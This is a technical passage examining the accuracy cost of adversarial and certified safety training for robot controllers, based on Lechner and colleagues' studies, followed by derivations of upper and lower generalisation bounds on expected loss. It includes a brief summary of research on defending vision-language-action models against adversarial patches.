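The overall error rates partly limit where the added errors can be. Validation error rose by 11.3 percentage points between the standard network and level 2. If p percent of scans fall inside the domains, errors there can account for at most p points of this rise, and only if the network went from always right to always wrong on those scans. So if p is below 11.3, error must also have risen outside the domains, sampling noise aside. Counting the validation scans inside the domains would give an estimate of p, but Lechner and colleagues do not report a count.

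The level 3 network's training accuracy was 57.3%. According to the follow-up, the samples are spread uniformly over the seven commands, three of which are forward commands, so a network that never drives forward can be right on at most four sevenths of the samples, or 57.1%. It seems likely that the level 3 network almost never gave forward commands and had learned the other four nearly perfectly. This would also explain why it failed the plain scenario, since a robot that can't move forward can't follow anyone. Accuracy for each command would confirm or rule out this explanation.

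If this explanation is right, the rule against driving forward near obstacles stopped the level 3 network from driving forward at all, and nearly all of its training errors were on scans where driving forward was correct. Those scans should lie outside the domains. This may have happened because an ordinary indoor scan with every reading below 4 metres enters a level 3 domain if just one reading is shortened to 20 centimetres. The network had to detect that reading whatever the other 540 were. Interval bound propagation makes this requirement even harder to certify because it overestimates the range of possible outputs.

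Lechner and colleagues report that when the scan network failed a scenario at one level, it also failed that scenario at every stricter level, and they take this as evidence of conditional errors. But a narrow hallway is probably harder than an open floor for any weakened controller, so the same pattern could appear if error had risen everywhere. They also observed that the level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, close to the border of the safety domains, which is more informative. Because the gesture network's errors occurred across all the scenarios, they conclude that those errors were transient.

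Longer training may explain part of the lost accuracy. The level 1 network fitted its training data better than the standard network but did worse on validation data, which is consistent with overfitting. In the 2022 follow-up, the team trained standard networks for 20 passes through the data and safety-trained ones for 2,000. If they did the same in 2021, the level 1 network had far more opportunity to overfit. Training both networks for the same number of passes would show how much of the 7.9-point fall in validation accuracy came from the safety requirement.

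### The 2022 follow-up

In 2022, Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer methods could remove the loss of accuracy. They trained 456 models for three robot tasks. Some were larger, and others had smoother activation functions or stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also tried vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and adversarial weight perturbation, which adds harmful noise to the weights during training.

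The first task was to steer a simulated car from camera images. For each model and attack radius from 0 to 8, the team ran 200 drives in summer and winter conditions like those in training, and 200 in autumn or at night, which the training data did not include. Most standard models completed all 200 drives in the familiar conditions without leaving the road. Heavy adversarial training impaired the larger convolutional network and the vision transformer less than the small network, but at the larger radii no model drove safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn.

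For gesture recognition, the team collected 459 new test images and trained each model from five random starts. The ResNet50's average test accuracy fell from 93.5% with standard training to 86.1% at ε = 1, 76.0% at ε = 2 and 51.8% at ε = 8. The largest vision transformer's accuracy rose from 85.9% with standard training to 89.9% at ε = 1. Plain adversarial training at ε = 8 reduced its accuracy to 47.2%, but with weight perturbation at the same radius it scored 88.9%. That model also classified 89.7% of the validation images correctly under attack.

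Adversarial training did not visibly reduce this transformer's accuracy at radii of 1 and 2, or at larger radii when the team added weight perturbation. The small gains could be due to chance, since most standard deviations were around 3 points. Lechner and colleagues measure the drop in accuracy against the best standard model of any kind, a small transformer that scored 94.1%. That is the right comparison for an engineer choosing a model, but comparing models with the same architecture is a better way to find out how adversarial training affects accuracy.

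The scan network improved less. Making it wider, from about 360,000 parameters to 5.7 million, gave these average validation accuracies with the original activation function and weight decay:

| Safety level | Narrowest network | Widest network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 85.2% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 53.9% |

At level 2, the extra width recovered 2.2 of the 6.9 points that the narrowest network had lost. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to accuracy outweighs the improvements by an order of magnitude, but this ratio is about three to one. With the smoother activation function, accuracy at levels 1 to 3 was only 52% to 54%, close to the level 3 results in the table, so those networks may also have stopped driving forward.

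No safety-trained scan network exceeded 80% accuracy, which Lechner and colleagues consider necessary for acceptable driving. They base this threshold on the 2021 robot runs, in which a network with 84.7% accuracy passed every scenario and one with 76.8% failed two. Any threshold between the two would fit those results equally well.

### The accuracy cost in newer models

Adversarially trained image classifiers still tend to be less accurate than ordinary models on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, those trained against attacks of up to 8 brightness steps were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. On ImageNet, where the training attacks were up to 4 steps, the average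 gap was 8.5 points.

Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on clean images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, though better architectures may account for some of the gain. The comparison is also limited because its newest models date from 2024 and about half of the architecture matches are approximate. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models tested against 8-step attacks used extra training data, which could make adversarial training appear to reduce accuracy less than it does.

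A newer method comes close to the accuracy of ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training a network on clean images and on attacks of several sizes, with the option of giving the clean images extra weight. A WideResNet-28-10 network trained this way reached 94.2% to 94.6% on clean images, compared with the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for ordinary training. It classified about 82% of images correctly under two-step attacks, the size used against the robot's camera, but fewer than half under eight-step attacks.

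Attacks succeed less often against larger models, but this doesn't show that larger models lose less accuracy when they are made robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the average success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. That average includes random perturbations and ordinary image corruptions, which are easier to withstand than an attack designed for a particular network.

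*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bound propagation as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) write that the resulting networks generally do far worse on clean data than conventional ones. They also found that researchers had often tuned these methods poorly. An automated search over training settings produced networks that beat many published results on both clean and certified accuracy. Better tuning might therefore recover some of the scan network's lost accuracy.

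Training for robustness seems to reduce ordinary performance much less in recent work on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, OpenVLA, by placing a patterned patch in the camera's view, then fine-tuned its image encoder to resist such patches. After fine-tuning, the failure rate on simulated tasks rose by about 1.5 points on average without an attack, but fell from 100% to between 39% and 91% with the patch, depending on the set of tasks. The fine-tuning penalises changes to the encoder's output on clean images, which probably helps preserve ordinary performance. Robust self-training works in a similar way.

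Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this defence on three such models and found that the success rate without an attack fell by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Each figure comes from about 500 simulated runs, so any single fall could be noise, but the rate fell in all six comparisons. The protection was also narrow, since OpenVLA models fine-tuned against one kind of patch succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs against another kind. A different defence protected against both kinds and reduced the success rate without an attack by less than half a percentage point.

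Both defences have small drawbacks, but neither certifies behaviour throughout a safety domain, so meeting the scan network's requirements could have larger ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried the patch defence on a physical robot arm, where it raised average success under a printed patch from 20.3% to 48.5%. Without a patch, the undefended arm's success was 68.0%, but they report no such figure for the defended arm, so their results don't show whether the defence reduces ordinary performance on a real robot.

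## The upper and lower bounds derived

To support their assumed lower bound on expected loss, Lechner and colleagues cite *Advanced Lectures on Machine Learning* (2004), a nine-chapter book edited by Bousquet, von Luxburg and Rätsch, without giving a chapter or page. The most likely source is the chapter *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* by Bousquet and colleagues (pages 169 to 207), but it could also be a chapter on concentration inequalities.

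Bousquet and colleagues write their error bound, the upper bound on expected loss introduced earlier, as

R(f̂) ≤ R_n(f̂) + B(n, G)

where G is the class of candidate models and f̂ is the model that the algorithm picks from it. Moving B to the other side gives R_n(f̂) ≥ R(f̂) − B(n, G), which is a lower bound, but on the training loss. It doesn't stop expected loss from being small. If R_n = 0.4 and B = 0.1, every R from 0 to 0.5 satisfies the inequality.

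The second half of Theorem 7 in the tutorial gives a lower bound on expected loss. Its slack grows with the richness of the class, whereas Lechner and colleagues assume no slack. The tutorial also contains, in separate places, the two steps needed to derive a much tighter lower bound for models that minimise their training loss.

### One model fixed in advance

Both bounds start from Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the limit on the robot's validation error earlier. If a model f is fixed before the data are collected, its losses on the n examples are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have expectation R(f). The chance that R_n(f) falls more than t below R(f) is then at most exp(−2nt²).

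To prove it, let d_i be R(f) minus the loss on example i, so that each d_i has expectation zero. For any positive number s, R(f) − R_n(f) reaches t exactly when exp(s(d_1 + … + d_n)) reaches exp(snt). By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expectation divided by c. Because the examples are independent, the expectation of exp(s(d_1 + … + d_n)) is the product of the expectations of the separate factors exp(s·d_i). Each of those is at most exp(s²/8), a standard lemma for quantities whose range has length 1. The chance is therefore at most

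exp(n · (s²/8 − st))

and the best choice, s = 4t, turns this into exp(−2nt²). Setting it equal to the failure probability α and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The same argument with the signs reversed gives R(f) ≥ R_n(f) − √(ln(1/α) / 2n). For 2,705 examples and α = 0.05, the slack is 0.024 in either direction. Each inequality can fail in up to 5% of samples. Replacing 1/α with 2/α ensures that both hold in at least 95% of samples, and raises the slack to 0.026. If the loss ranges from 0 to b rather than 0 to 1, the slack is b times as large.

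The derivation requires independence to turn one expectation into a product. If the robot's log held 270 different scans with about ten copies of each, the right n would be 270 and the slack would be 0.074.

### Many models at once

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the training loss of a model chosen using the training data. Each model has its own set of unlucky samples, on which its training loss is far below its expected loss. Each set is improbable, but the sets differ between models, so the sample drawn may well be unlucky for at least one model.

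In the worst case, the class G contains every possible function. For any sample, it then includes a lookup table like the one described earlier, with R_n = 0 and R = 1. Bousquet and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, because the function changes with the sample.

The effect also appears in small classes. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each guess a two-way label independently at random, and we test them on ten examples. The chance that a particular one gets all ten right is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. In that case, a search for the smallest training error will select a classifier with no training errors, although its expected error is still 0.5.

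The union bound handles this by requiring the inequality to hold for all the candidates together. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With N models, the chance that any of them has R − R_n above t is therefore at most N · exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √((ln N + ln(1/α)) / 2n) for every f in G

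Since this holds for every model in the class, it holds for the one the algorithm picks, regardless of how the algorithm picks it. The complexity term ln N increases the slack, but it grows slowly. With 2,705 examples, the slack is 0.024 for a single model, 0.043 for 1,000 candidates, and 0.056 for a million.

Neural networks have far more candidates than that. Bousquet and colleagues interpret the complexity term as the number of bits needed to specify one function in the class. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, so N is 2 to the power 32,000,000 and ln N is about 22.2 million. With 2,705 examples, the slack is then about 64, although the loss cannot exceed 1. For the robot's scan network, which has 361,127 parameters, the slack is about 38. With this many examples, the slack falls below 1 only if the model fits into about 7,800 bits, or 243 parameters.

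A refinement in the tutorial gives each model f its own share p(f) of the failure probability, with the shares summing to 1. This replaces ln N with ln(1/p(f)), so models that the designer considers likely in advance get a smaller slack. The designer has to choose the shares before seeing the data, because giving the whole share to the trained model afterwards would bring back the problem the union bound was meant to solve.

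### Counting labellings and fitting noise

A class with real-valued weights contains infinitely many models, so the union bound in its simple form gives an infinite slack. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this by counting the ways in which a class can label a finite set of points. For two-class problems, the growth function S(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on n points. It is at most 2ⁿ, however many models there are. With probability at least 1 − α, every f in the class satisfies

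R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + 2√(2(ln S(2n) + ln(2/α)) / n)

The expected loss R depends on how a model labels every possible input, so the proof replaces it with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of n examples. The bound contains 2n because only the labels on the 2n points in the two samples then matter. Models that label all these points alike count as one, so the union bound applies to a finite number of labellings.

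The VC dimension h is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For flat boundaries in d dimensions, it is d + 1. Once n exceeds h, the growth function is at most (en/h)^h, where e is about 2.718. This bound is polynomial in n, so the complexity term becomes h · ln(2en/h) and the slack shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

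A classifier that uses a straight line to decide from two laser readings whether the robot may drive forward has h = 3 and, with 2,705 examples, a slack of 0.29. A linear classifier that uses all 541 readings has h = 542 and a slack of 2.3, so the bound is vacuous even for a linear classifier. The number of parameters does not always indicate the VC dimension. The tutorial's example is a class that labels a number x by the sign of sin(tx). This class has one parameter, t, but can label arbitrarily large sets in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

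VC bounds hold for every data distribution, which makes them loose for most. Rademacher bounds use the actual inputs instead. Replace the labels of the n training inputs with coin flips, find the model in the class that fits these random labels best, and record its error. Repeat this with many sets of coin flips and call the average error e_rand. The Rademacher average of a two-class model class is then 1 − 2·e_rand. It is close to 0 if the class can do no better than guess and equal to 1 if it can fit any labels whatever. Bousquet and colleagues derive the bound

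R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + (1 − 2·e_rand) + √(2 ln(2/α) / n)

again for every f in the class with probability at least 1 − α. The last term is 0.052 for 2,705 examples. If the best fit to random labels still gets 45% of them wrong, the Rademacher average is 0.1 and the whole slack is 0.152. If the class can memorise every set of random labels, the slack exceeds 1.

Computing the Rademacher average requires no data beyond the training inputs, but it requires the best fit to each set of random labels. If the optimiser stopped before finding that fit, the measured error would be too large, which would make the class look less flexible than it is and the slack too small.

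### The lower bound on average

Operations researchers proved the most useful fact about the lower bound while working on planning problems. In one such problem, a trucking company must position its vehicles in the morning before it knows which shipments customers will want. The ideal plan has the lowest expected cost over all possible demand patterns, of which there are about a trillion. In practice, a planner samples n patterns and finds the plan with the lowest average cost over that sample, a method called sample-average approximation. Training has the same form, with models in place of plans, examples in place of demand patterns, and loss in place of cost.

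Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, prove that the minimum cost on a sample is, on average, no higher than the true minimum. Together with the fact that no plan can beat the true minimum, this gives, in the notation of learning,

E[min R_n] ≤ min R ≤ E[R(f̂)]

where the expectations are over samples, each minimum is over the models in the class, and f̂ is the empirical risk minimiser. The proof is short. For any one model f, the smallest training loss on a sample is at most R_n(f). Taking expectations, E[min R_n] is at most E[R_n(f)], which equals R(f) because f is fixed. This is true of every model, including the best one, so E[min R_n] ≤ min R. The second inequality holds because f̂ belongs to the class and so cannot have a smaller expected loss than the best model in it.

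Lechner and colleagues' assumption therefore holds on average, without slack, for a model that exactly minimises its training loss. Mak and colleagues explain this result by the optimiser's "inside information". The optimiser has to do well only on the examples in the sample, whereas solving the true problem requires a compromise across all possible outcomes.

The result does not require the loss to be convex or smooth, and it holds for a class of any size, so it applies to neural networks. Mak and colleagues also note that the examples need not be independent, as long as the average loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. For example, scans from one continuous drive would meet this condition if each scan, taken by itself, had the distribution P.

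They also prove that, as n grows, the minimiser's average training loss either rises towards min R or stays the same. The average loss over n + 1 examples equals the average of the n + 1 averages that each leave out one example. A single model chosen to minimise all of these together can do no better than n + 1 models, each chosen to minimise one of them.

A bound that holds on average over samples may not hold for the one sample an engineer has. For their test problems, Mak and colleagues solved the sampled problem 30 times, each time with fresh data, and computed a confidence interval from the 30 minima. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2005) also reviews a procedure that requires solving about 30 optimisation problems. To do the same for a neural network, an engineer would have to collect 30 separate training sets and train a network to the exact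 minimum on each.

### Two constant classifiers

The smallest interesting class has two models, one that always answers +1 and one that always answers −1. Suppose there are three training examples and a fair coin decides each label. Both models have an expected error of 0.5. With probability 1/4 all three labels agree, and one of the models has a training error of 0. Otherwise the labels split two to one, and the lower training error is 1/3. The model with the lower training error therefore has an average training error of 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25, half its expected error.

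The coin flips are the random labels in the Rademacher average, which is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for this class and n = 3. The average training error also rises with the sample size, as Theorem 2 of Mak and colleagues requires. It is 0 with one example, because one of the two models always gets a single label right. It is 0.25 with two or three examples, 0.3125 with four and about 0.46 with a hundred.

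Now suppose that labels are +1 nine times in ten. "Always +1" has an expected error of 0.1 and "always −1" one of 0.9. Three examples can turn out in four ways:

| Labels equal to −1 | Probability | Model chosen | Training error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9% | always +1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 24.3% | always +1 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.7% | always −1 | 0.333 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1% | always −1 | 0 | 0.9 |

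The average training error (0.09) is below the smallest expected error (0.1), which is below the average expected error of the chosen model (about 0.122), as the theorem requires. But in 24.3% of samples, the chosen model's training error is more than three times its expected error. The lower bound without slack is false for those samples, even though the data are iid and the model is an exact minimiser.

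More data makes violations smaller but not rarer. With 2,705 examples, the minimiser is almost always the "always +1" classifier, whose training error is the share of −1 labels in the sample. That share is above 0.1 about half the time but hardly ever above 0.124, so the inequality almost always holds with an allowance of 0.024.

### The lower bound for one sample

A lower bound with such an allowance holds for any class of models. Let f* be the model in the class with the smallest expected loss. Nobody knows which model this is, but it doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model applies to it. (If no model attains the smallest value exactly, one that comes within 0.0001 of it will do, and the result changes by at most 0.0001.)

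Let f̂ be the trained model, which need not be an exact minimiser, and let τ = R_n(f̂) − R_n(f*) be its optimisation error. Three steps lead from the expected loss of the trained model to its training loss:

1. R(f̂) ≥ R(f*), because no model in the class has a smaller expected loss than f*.
2. R(f*) ≥ R_n(f*) − √(ln(1/α) / 2n) with probability at least 1 − α, by Hoeffding's inequality.
3. R_n(f*) = R_n(f̂) − τ, by the definition of τ.

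Together they give, with probability at least 1 − α,

R(f̂) ≥ R_n(f̂) − √(ln(1/α) / 2n) − τ

The number of models in the class doesn't appear in the bound. An exact minimiser's training loss is no higher than that of f*, so τ ≤ 0 and can be dropped. The derivation uses two facts from the tutorial by Bousquet and colleagues: Hoeffding's inequality holds for a fixed function, and f*, the best function on the distribution, cannot have a smaller training loss than the minimiser. They use these facts to show that the minimiser is not much worse than f*. In their lecture notes *ECE 543*, Hajek and Raginsky (2019) do the same with a sum of three differences, the second of which compares training losses.

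The weak point of the bound is the optimisation error τ, which nobody can compute because f* is unknown. A training curve that has levelled off doesn't show that τ is small. If the loss cannot be negative, then τ ≤ R_n(f̂), but substituting this into the bound gives only R(f̂) ≥ −√(ln(1/α) / 2n), which is true of every model. The bound is therefore informative only if there is reason to think that training came close to the loss of f* on the sample, and whether gradient descent on a neural network does so is a separate question.

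R, R_n and τ must also all refer to the same loss. A small τ for the smooth loss that training minimises supports a lower bound on that loss, but doesn't directly support one on the share of wrong answers.

### Penalties and safety domains

In practice the training objective is often the training loss plus a penalty, J(f) = R_n(f) + Ω(f), where Ω is fixed before seeing the data. The trained model's training loss may then be well above the minimum, because a worse fit can allow a smaller penalty. The lower bound still holds because the penalty cancels.

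Let f* now be the model that minimises R(f) + Ω(f), the same objective with the expected loss in place of the training loss. This model is again independent of the sample. Let τ = J(f̂) − J(f*), and write s for the slack √(ln(1/α) / 2n). Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

R(f̂) + Ω(f̂) ≥ R(f*) + Ω(f*) ≥ R_n(f*) − s + Ω(f*) = R_n(f̂) + Ω(f̂) − s − τ

The first inequality holds because f* minimises R + Ω, the second is Hoeffding's inequality, and the last step is the definition of τ. Subtracting Ω(f̂) from both ends leaves the same bound as before:

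R(f̂) ≥ R_n(f̂) − s − τ

Weight decay is a penalty of this kind because it depends only on the weights. The safety term of Lechner and colleagues, λ·W(f), is also one, as long as they chose λ and the domains without looking at the training sample, because W depends on the network and the domains, not on the scans. The same is true when interval bound propagation replaces the worst-case loss with a computed upper limit.

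The robot's strictest scan network, at safety level 3, had a training error of 42.7%, far above the smallest error its architecture allows. It could still have been close to the minimum of the full objective, in which case the lower bound would apply.

If a team tries ten preset values of λ and keeps the one it prefers, the penalty is no longer independent of the data. Each value has its own f*, and Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for all ten. Replacing 1/α with 10/α corrects for this and raises the slack for 2,705 examples from 0.024 to 0.031. The same correction works for a choice among ten preset architectures.

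Adversarial training doesn't fit this form because it puts a region around each training input, so the regions change with the sample. The derivation still works if the loss on an example is defined as the largest loss within distance ε of it. An adversarially trained network's expected loss under attack is then at least its training loss under attack, minus s and τ.

The repaired version of Lechner and colleagues' theorem used the lower bound to show that the expected loss is at least the safety threshold δ. With the slack included, this requires δ ≤ R_n(f̂) − s − τ. For 2,705 scans and 95% confidence, the threshold must be at least 0.024 + τ below the training loss. A network with a training loss of 0.02, whatever its loss inside the domains, cannot satisfy this for any positive δ unless τ is negative.

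### The size of each slack

The upper and lower bounds differ greatly for large models. The table shows the slack in each bound at α = 0.05, both for the number of examples in the robot's training set and for one million examples.

| Bound and class of models | 2,705 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Upper, one model fixed in advance | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| Upper, 1,000 models | 0.043 | 0.0022 |
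| Upper, VC, linear in 2 inputs | 0.29 | 0.019 |
| Upper, VC, linear in 541 inputs | 2.3 | 0.20 |
| Upper, a million 32-bit parameters | 64 | 3.3 |
| Lower, any class | 0.024 + τ | 0.0012 + τ |

This is because a minimiser's training loss can be far below its expected loss but is unlikely to be far above it. One of an enormous number of models may happen to fit the sample well, and an upper bound has to allow for all of them. If the smallest training loss is high, the training loss of f* is at least as high, and a single fixed model's training loss is far above its expected loss only in an unusual sample.

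The value of 64 comes from the union bound, not from the network. The VC bound's slack for 2,705 examples never exceeds about 3.3, because no class can label 2n points in more than 2^(2n) ways. A bound with that much slack is still vacuous, but other methods give much tighter upper bounds for some networks.

Even with a small slack, the lower bound can be uninformative, because a loss is always at least zero. Suppose the robot's networks had exactly minimised objectives based on their reported error rates. The standard network's training error of 1.2% is less than the slack, so its lower bound would be negative. The level 2 network's training error of 2.9% would give an expected error of at least 0.5%, and the level 3 network's 42.7% would give at least 40%. For the level 2 network, the validation scans gave a much higher lower limit of 21.5%.

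Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when errors are rare, because a 0-1 loss that is nearly always 0 varies very little. Bousquet and colleagues also state Bernstein's inequality, which takes this into account. The chance that a fixed model with expected error R has a training error more than t above it is at most

exp(−nt² / (2R(1 − R) + 2t/3))

If a model exactly minimises training error, with no penalty term, a training error of 1.2% on 2,705 examples implies an expected error of at least about 0.7%, with 95% confidence. If the training error is zero, the lower bound is also zero, and refining the bound cannot raise it.

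### Models that do not minimise training loss

The lower bound depends on the model having been trained to reduce the loss. A lookup table could store the *wrong* command for every training scan and return the right one for all others. Its training loss would be 1 and its expected loss close to 0. The τ in the bound would then be close to 1 and cancel the whole training loss. So iid data alone, without a condition on how the model was produced, does not make training loss even an approximate lower bound on expected loss.

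A uniform bound covers such cases because it holds for every model in the class. For a finite class, Hajek and Raginsky prove that the chance of any model having |R − R_n| of at least t is at most 2N · exp(−2nt²). The absolute value gives both directions. For the lower one alone, the factor of 2 is unnecessary and

R(f) ≥ R_n(f) − √((ln N + ln(1/α)) / 2n) for every f in G

Suppose a team has twenty controllers whose designers never saw the 2,705 scans, and picks the one that uses the least battery power on those scans. The team does not consider the loss, so τ could be large. The uniform bound still implies that the chosen controller's expected loss is at least R_n − 0.033.

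The complexity term enters the lower bound in the same way for richer classes. Hajek and Raginsky bound the expected value of the largest |R − R_n| in a class by twice a Rademacher average, so a class that can fit random labels has no useful uniform bound in either direction.

The lower bound in Theorem 7 of Bousquet and colleagues has the same weakness. With probability at least 1 − α, every f in a class of two-class models satisfies

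R(f) ≥ R_n(f) − 2√(R_n(f) · (ln S(2n) + ln(4/α)) / n)

For small classes this improves on Hoeffding's inequality when the training error is low, because the slack shrinks with R_n. But if the class can label some set of 2n points in every possible way, ln S(2n) equals 2n · ln 2 and the slack is more than 2.3 times the square root of R_n. Since R_n is at most 1, its square root is at least R_n, so the right-hand side is never positive. If Lechner and colleagues had this theorem in mind, it supports their assumption only for model classes much smaller than those of most neural networks.

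## When the lower bound holds for trained neural networks

The lower bound derived above is R(f̂) ≥ R_n(f̂) − √(ln(1/α) / 2n) − τ. It requires independent examples from one fixed distribution, a loss with a known maximum, the same loss in training and evaluation, and a penalty fixed before training. The bound is informative only if the optimisation error τ is small. Ordinary network training meets some of these conditions, and simple changes can make it meet others, but nobody can check τ directly.

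### The loss and the penalty

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is −ln q when the network gives the correct answer a probability of q. This loss grows without limit as q approaches zero. However, the derivation applies Hoeffding's inequality only to f*, the best model on the full distribution, so only that model's loss needs a maximum. A designer can guarantee one by mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into every output. If the scan network's output is 99% its own probabilities and 1% an equal chance for each of the seven commands, q is at least 0.01/7 and the loss is at most ln 700, about 6.55. For 2,705 examples and 95% confidence, the slack is 6.55 × 0.0235, about 0.15. This is tolerable, since uniform guessing among the seven commands has a cross-entropy of ln 7, about 1.95.

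The condition that training and evaluation use the same loss usually fails. Safety arguments mostly concern wrong answers, and a lower bound on cross-entropy implies nothing about how many there are. For example, a network that always gives the correct command a probability of 0.74 has a cross-entropy of 0.30 and makes no errors. An upper bound on cross-entropy does give an upper bound on the error rate, but this doesn't help an argument that needs a lower bound. When the network answers wrongly, the correct answer had a probability of at most one half, so the loss was at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by 0.69.

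Teams usually choose the strength of a penalty such as weight decay by training several networks and keeping the setting that does best on validation data. The correction for trying several values of λ works here too, provided that it counts every combination of settings the search could have returned. Even heavy tuning adds little slack. A search over three settings with 100 possible values each has a million possible results, which raises the slack for 2,705 examples from 0.024 to 0.056.

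### Why nobody can observe τ

The optimisation error τ depends on the unknown model f*. Because f* is fixed, its training loss and expected loss are close, so τ is roughly R_n(f̂) − R(f*), the training loss reached minus the smallest expected loss possible in the class. Measuring τ would therefore require knowing R(f*). But R(f*) is already a lower bound on the expected loss of every network in the class, so anyone who knew it wouldn't need the training loss.

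An engineer can sometimes show that τ is large. Any other network with the same architecture has an expected loss of at least R(f*), so its held-out loss puts a rough ceiling on R(f*). The robot's level 3 scan network had a training error of 42.7%, while the standard network erred on 15.3% of validation scans. Allowing for sampling noise, τ for the error rate alone was therefore at least about 0.25, and most of the 42.7% cannot count towards a floor. (With the safety penalty included in the objective, τ could still be small.)

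Showing that τ is small is harder. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) defines optimisation error as the difference between the training loss reached and the smallest training loss possible on the sample. On any given sample, τ cannot exceed this difference, because the training loss of f* cannot be below that minimum. In convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, theorems bound the difference in terms of the number of training steps. Neural networks have no such general guarantee.

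A flat training curve does not show that the training loss is near its minimum. Suppose a two-class network starts with all its weights at zero, has hidden units that output zero when their input is zero, and trains on equally many examples of each class. The gradient over the full training set is exactly zero, so the cross-entropy stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, for as long as training runs. The classes might still be easy to separate, in which case τ, the gap between the training loss and its minimum, is nearly 0.69, and subtracting it leaves almost nothing of the training loss in the lower bound.

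In one special case the data themselves supply a usable floor. Since τ is at most R_n(f̂) − min R_n, the bound implies

R(f̂) ≥ min R_n − √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

where the minimum is over all models in the class. The trained network's own loss has dropped out, so the inequality holds however anyone trained it. Suppose 200 pairs of the robot's training scans were identical but had different commands. Every network errs on at least one scan in each pair, so the minimum training error is at least 200/2,705, or 7.4%, and the expected error is at least 5.0% with 95% confidence. Two scans of 541 readings will hardly ever match exactly, but short texts and coarse measurements often do.

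### Recorded losses that exceed expected loss

Training loss can exceed expected loss because training is still at an early stage. An untrained network's random weights do not depend on the data, so its training loss is above its expected loss in about half of all samples. After a short run that has used 500 of 2,705 scans, the other 2,205 have not yet affected the weights, so chance still largely determines whether training loss is above or below expected loss.

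More often, a training program records a number other than R_n, which in the bound is the average loss of the finished network on the original examples, with the network operating as it will in use. Several common techniques make the recorded number higher than R_n.

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, but every unit is on when the network is in use. For example, an output might add ten contributions of 0.1 to reach a target of 1. If dropout removes each contribution half the time and doubles it otherwise, the output still averages 1, but its variance is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The recorded squared loss therefore averages 0.1, while the loss in use is 0.

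Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the examples. Suppose the seven commands are equally common, and 30% of the altered scans hide the person entirely. The network can only guess on those scans and is wrong six times in seven, which adds 25.7 percentage points to the recorded error. If it errs on 5% of intact scans, the recorded error is 29.2%, nearly six times the error in use. Simeone and Romano explain dropout and augmentation as ways to reduce how much information the weights carry about the particular training sample, which should also shrink the true gap. The higher recorded loss and the smaller true gap both make the recorded loss more likely to exceed the expected loss.

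Label smoothing makes each training label slightly uncertain. With seven commands and a smoothing of 0.1, the target probability is about 0.914 for the correct command and 0.014 for each of the others. No network can reach a recorded cross-entropy below 0.446 on these targets. A network that matches them perfectly has a cross-entropy of 0.09 on the original labels and makes no errors. Deliberate label noise has a similar effect. If a team changes 10% of the training labels to wrong ones and the network still learns the right rule, the training error is 10% and the expected error on clean labels is zero. A network that memorised the wrong labels would have a training error of zero.

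Adversarial training records the loss on attacked inputs, which explains the gesture network's high training error. Some programs also record the whole objective, including penalties, instead of the loss alone.

Averaging the training loss over an epoch (one pass through the data) can put it above the validation loss even with no alterations. If the loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 1.0 during the first epoch, the average is 1.5. A validation loss of 1.1 at the end of that epoch is below this average, although the network at that point does slightly better on its training data. The effect shrinks as training slows. When the loss falls by 0.02 per epoch, the average is only about 0.01 too high.

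Engineers can compute R_n by running the trained network over the original training examples with dropout and augmentation switched off. But the optimiser was minimising the altered loss, so a small τ for that loss doesn't imply a small τ for R_n. The derivation then supports a lower bound on the expected *altered* loss, for example the loss with dropout left on.

### Single-pass training

If training uses each example only once, the recorded loss has a much better justification. Let f_t be the network just before step t. Its weights depend on the earlier batches, and the new batch is independent of them. Given f_t, the average loss on the new batch therefore has the expectation

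E[batch loss | f_t] = R(f_t)

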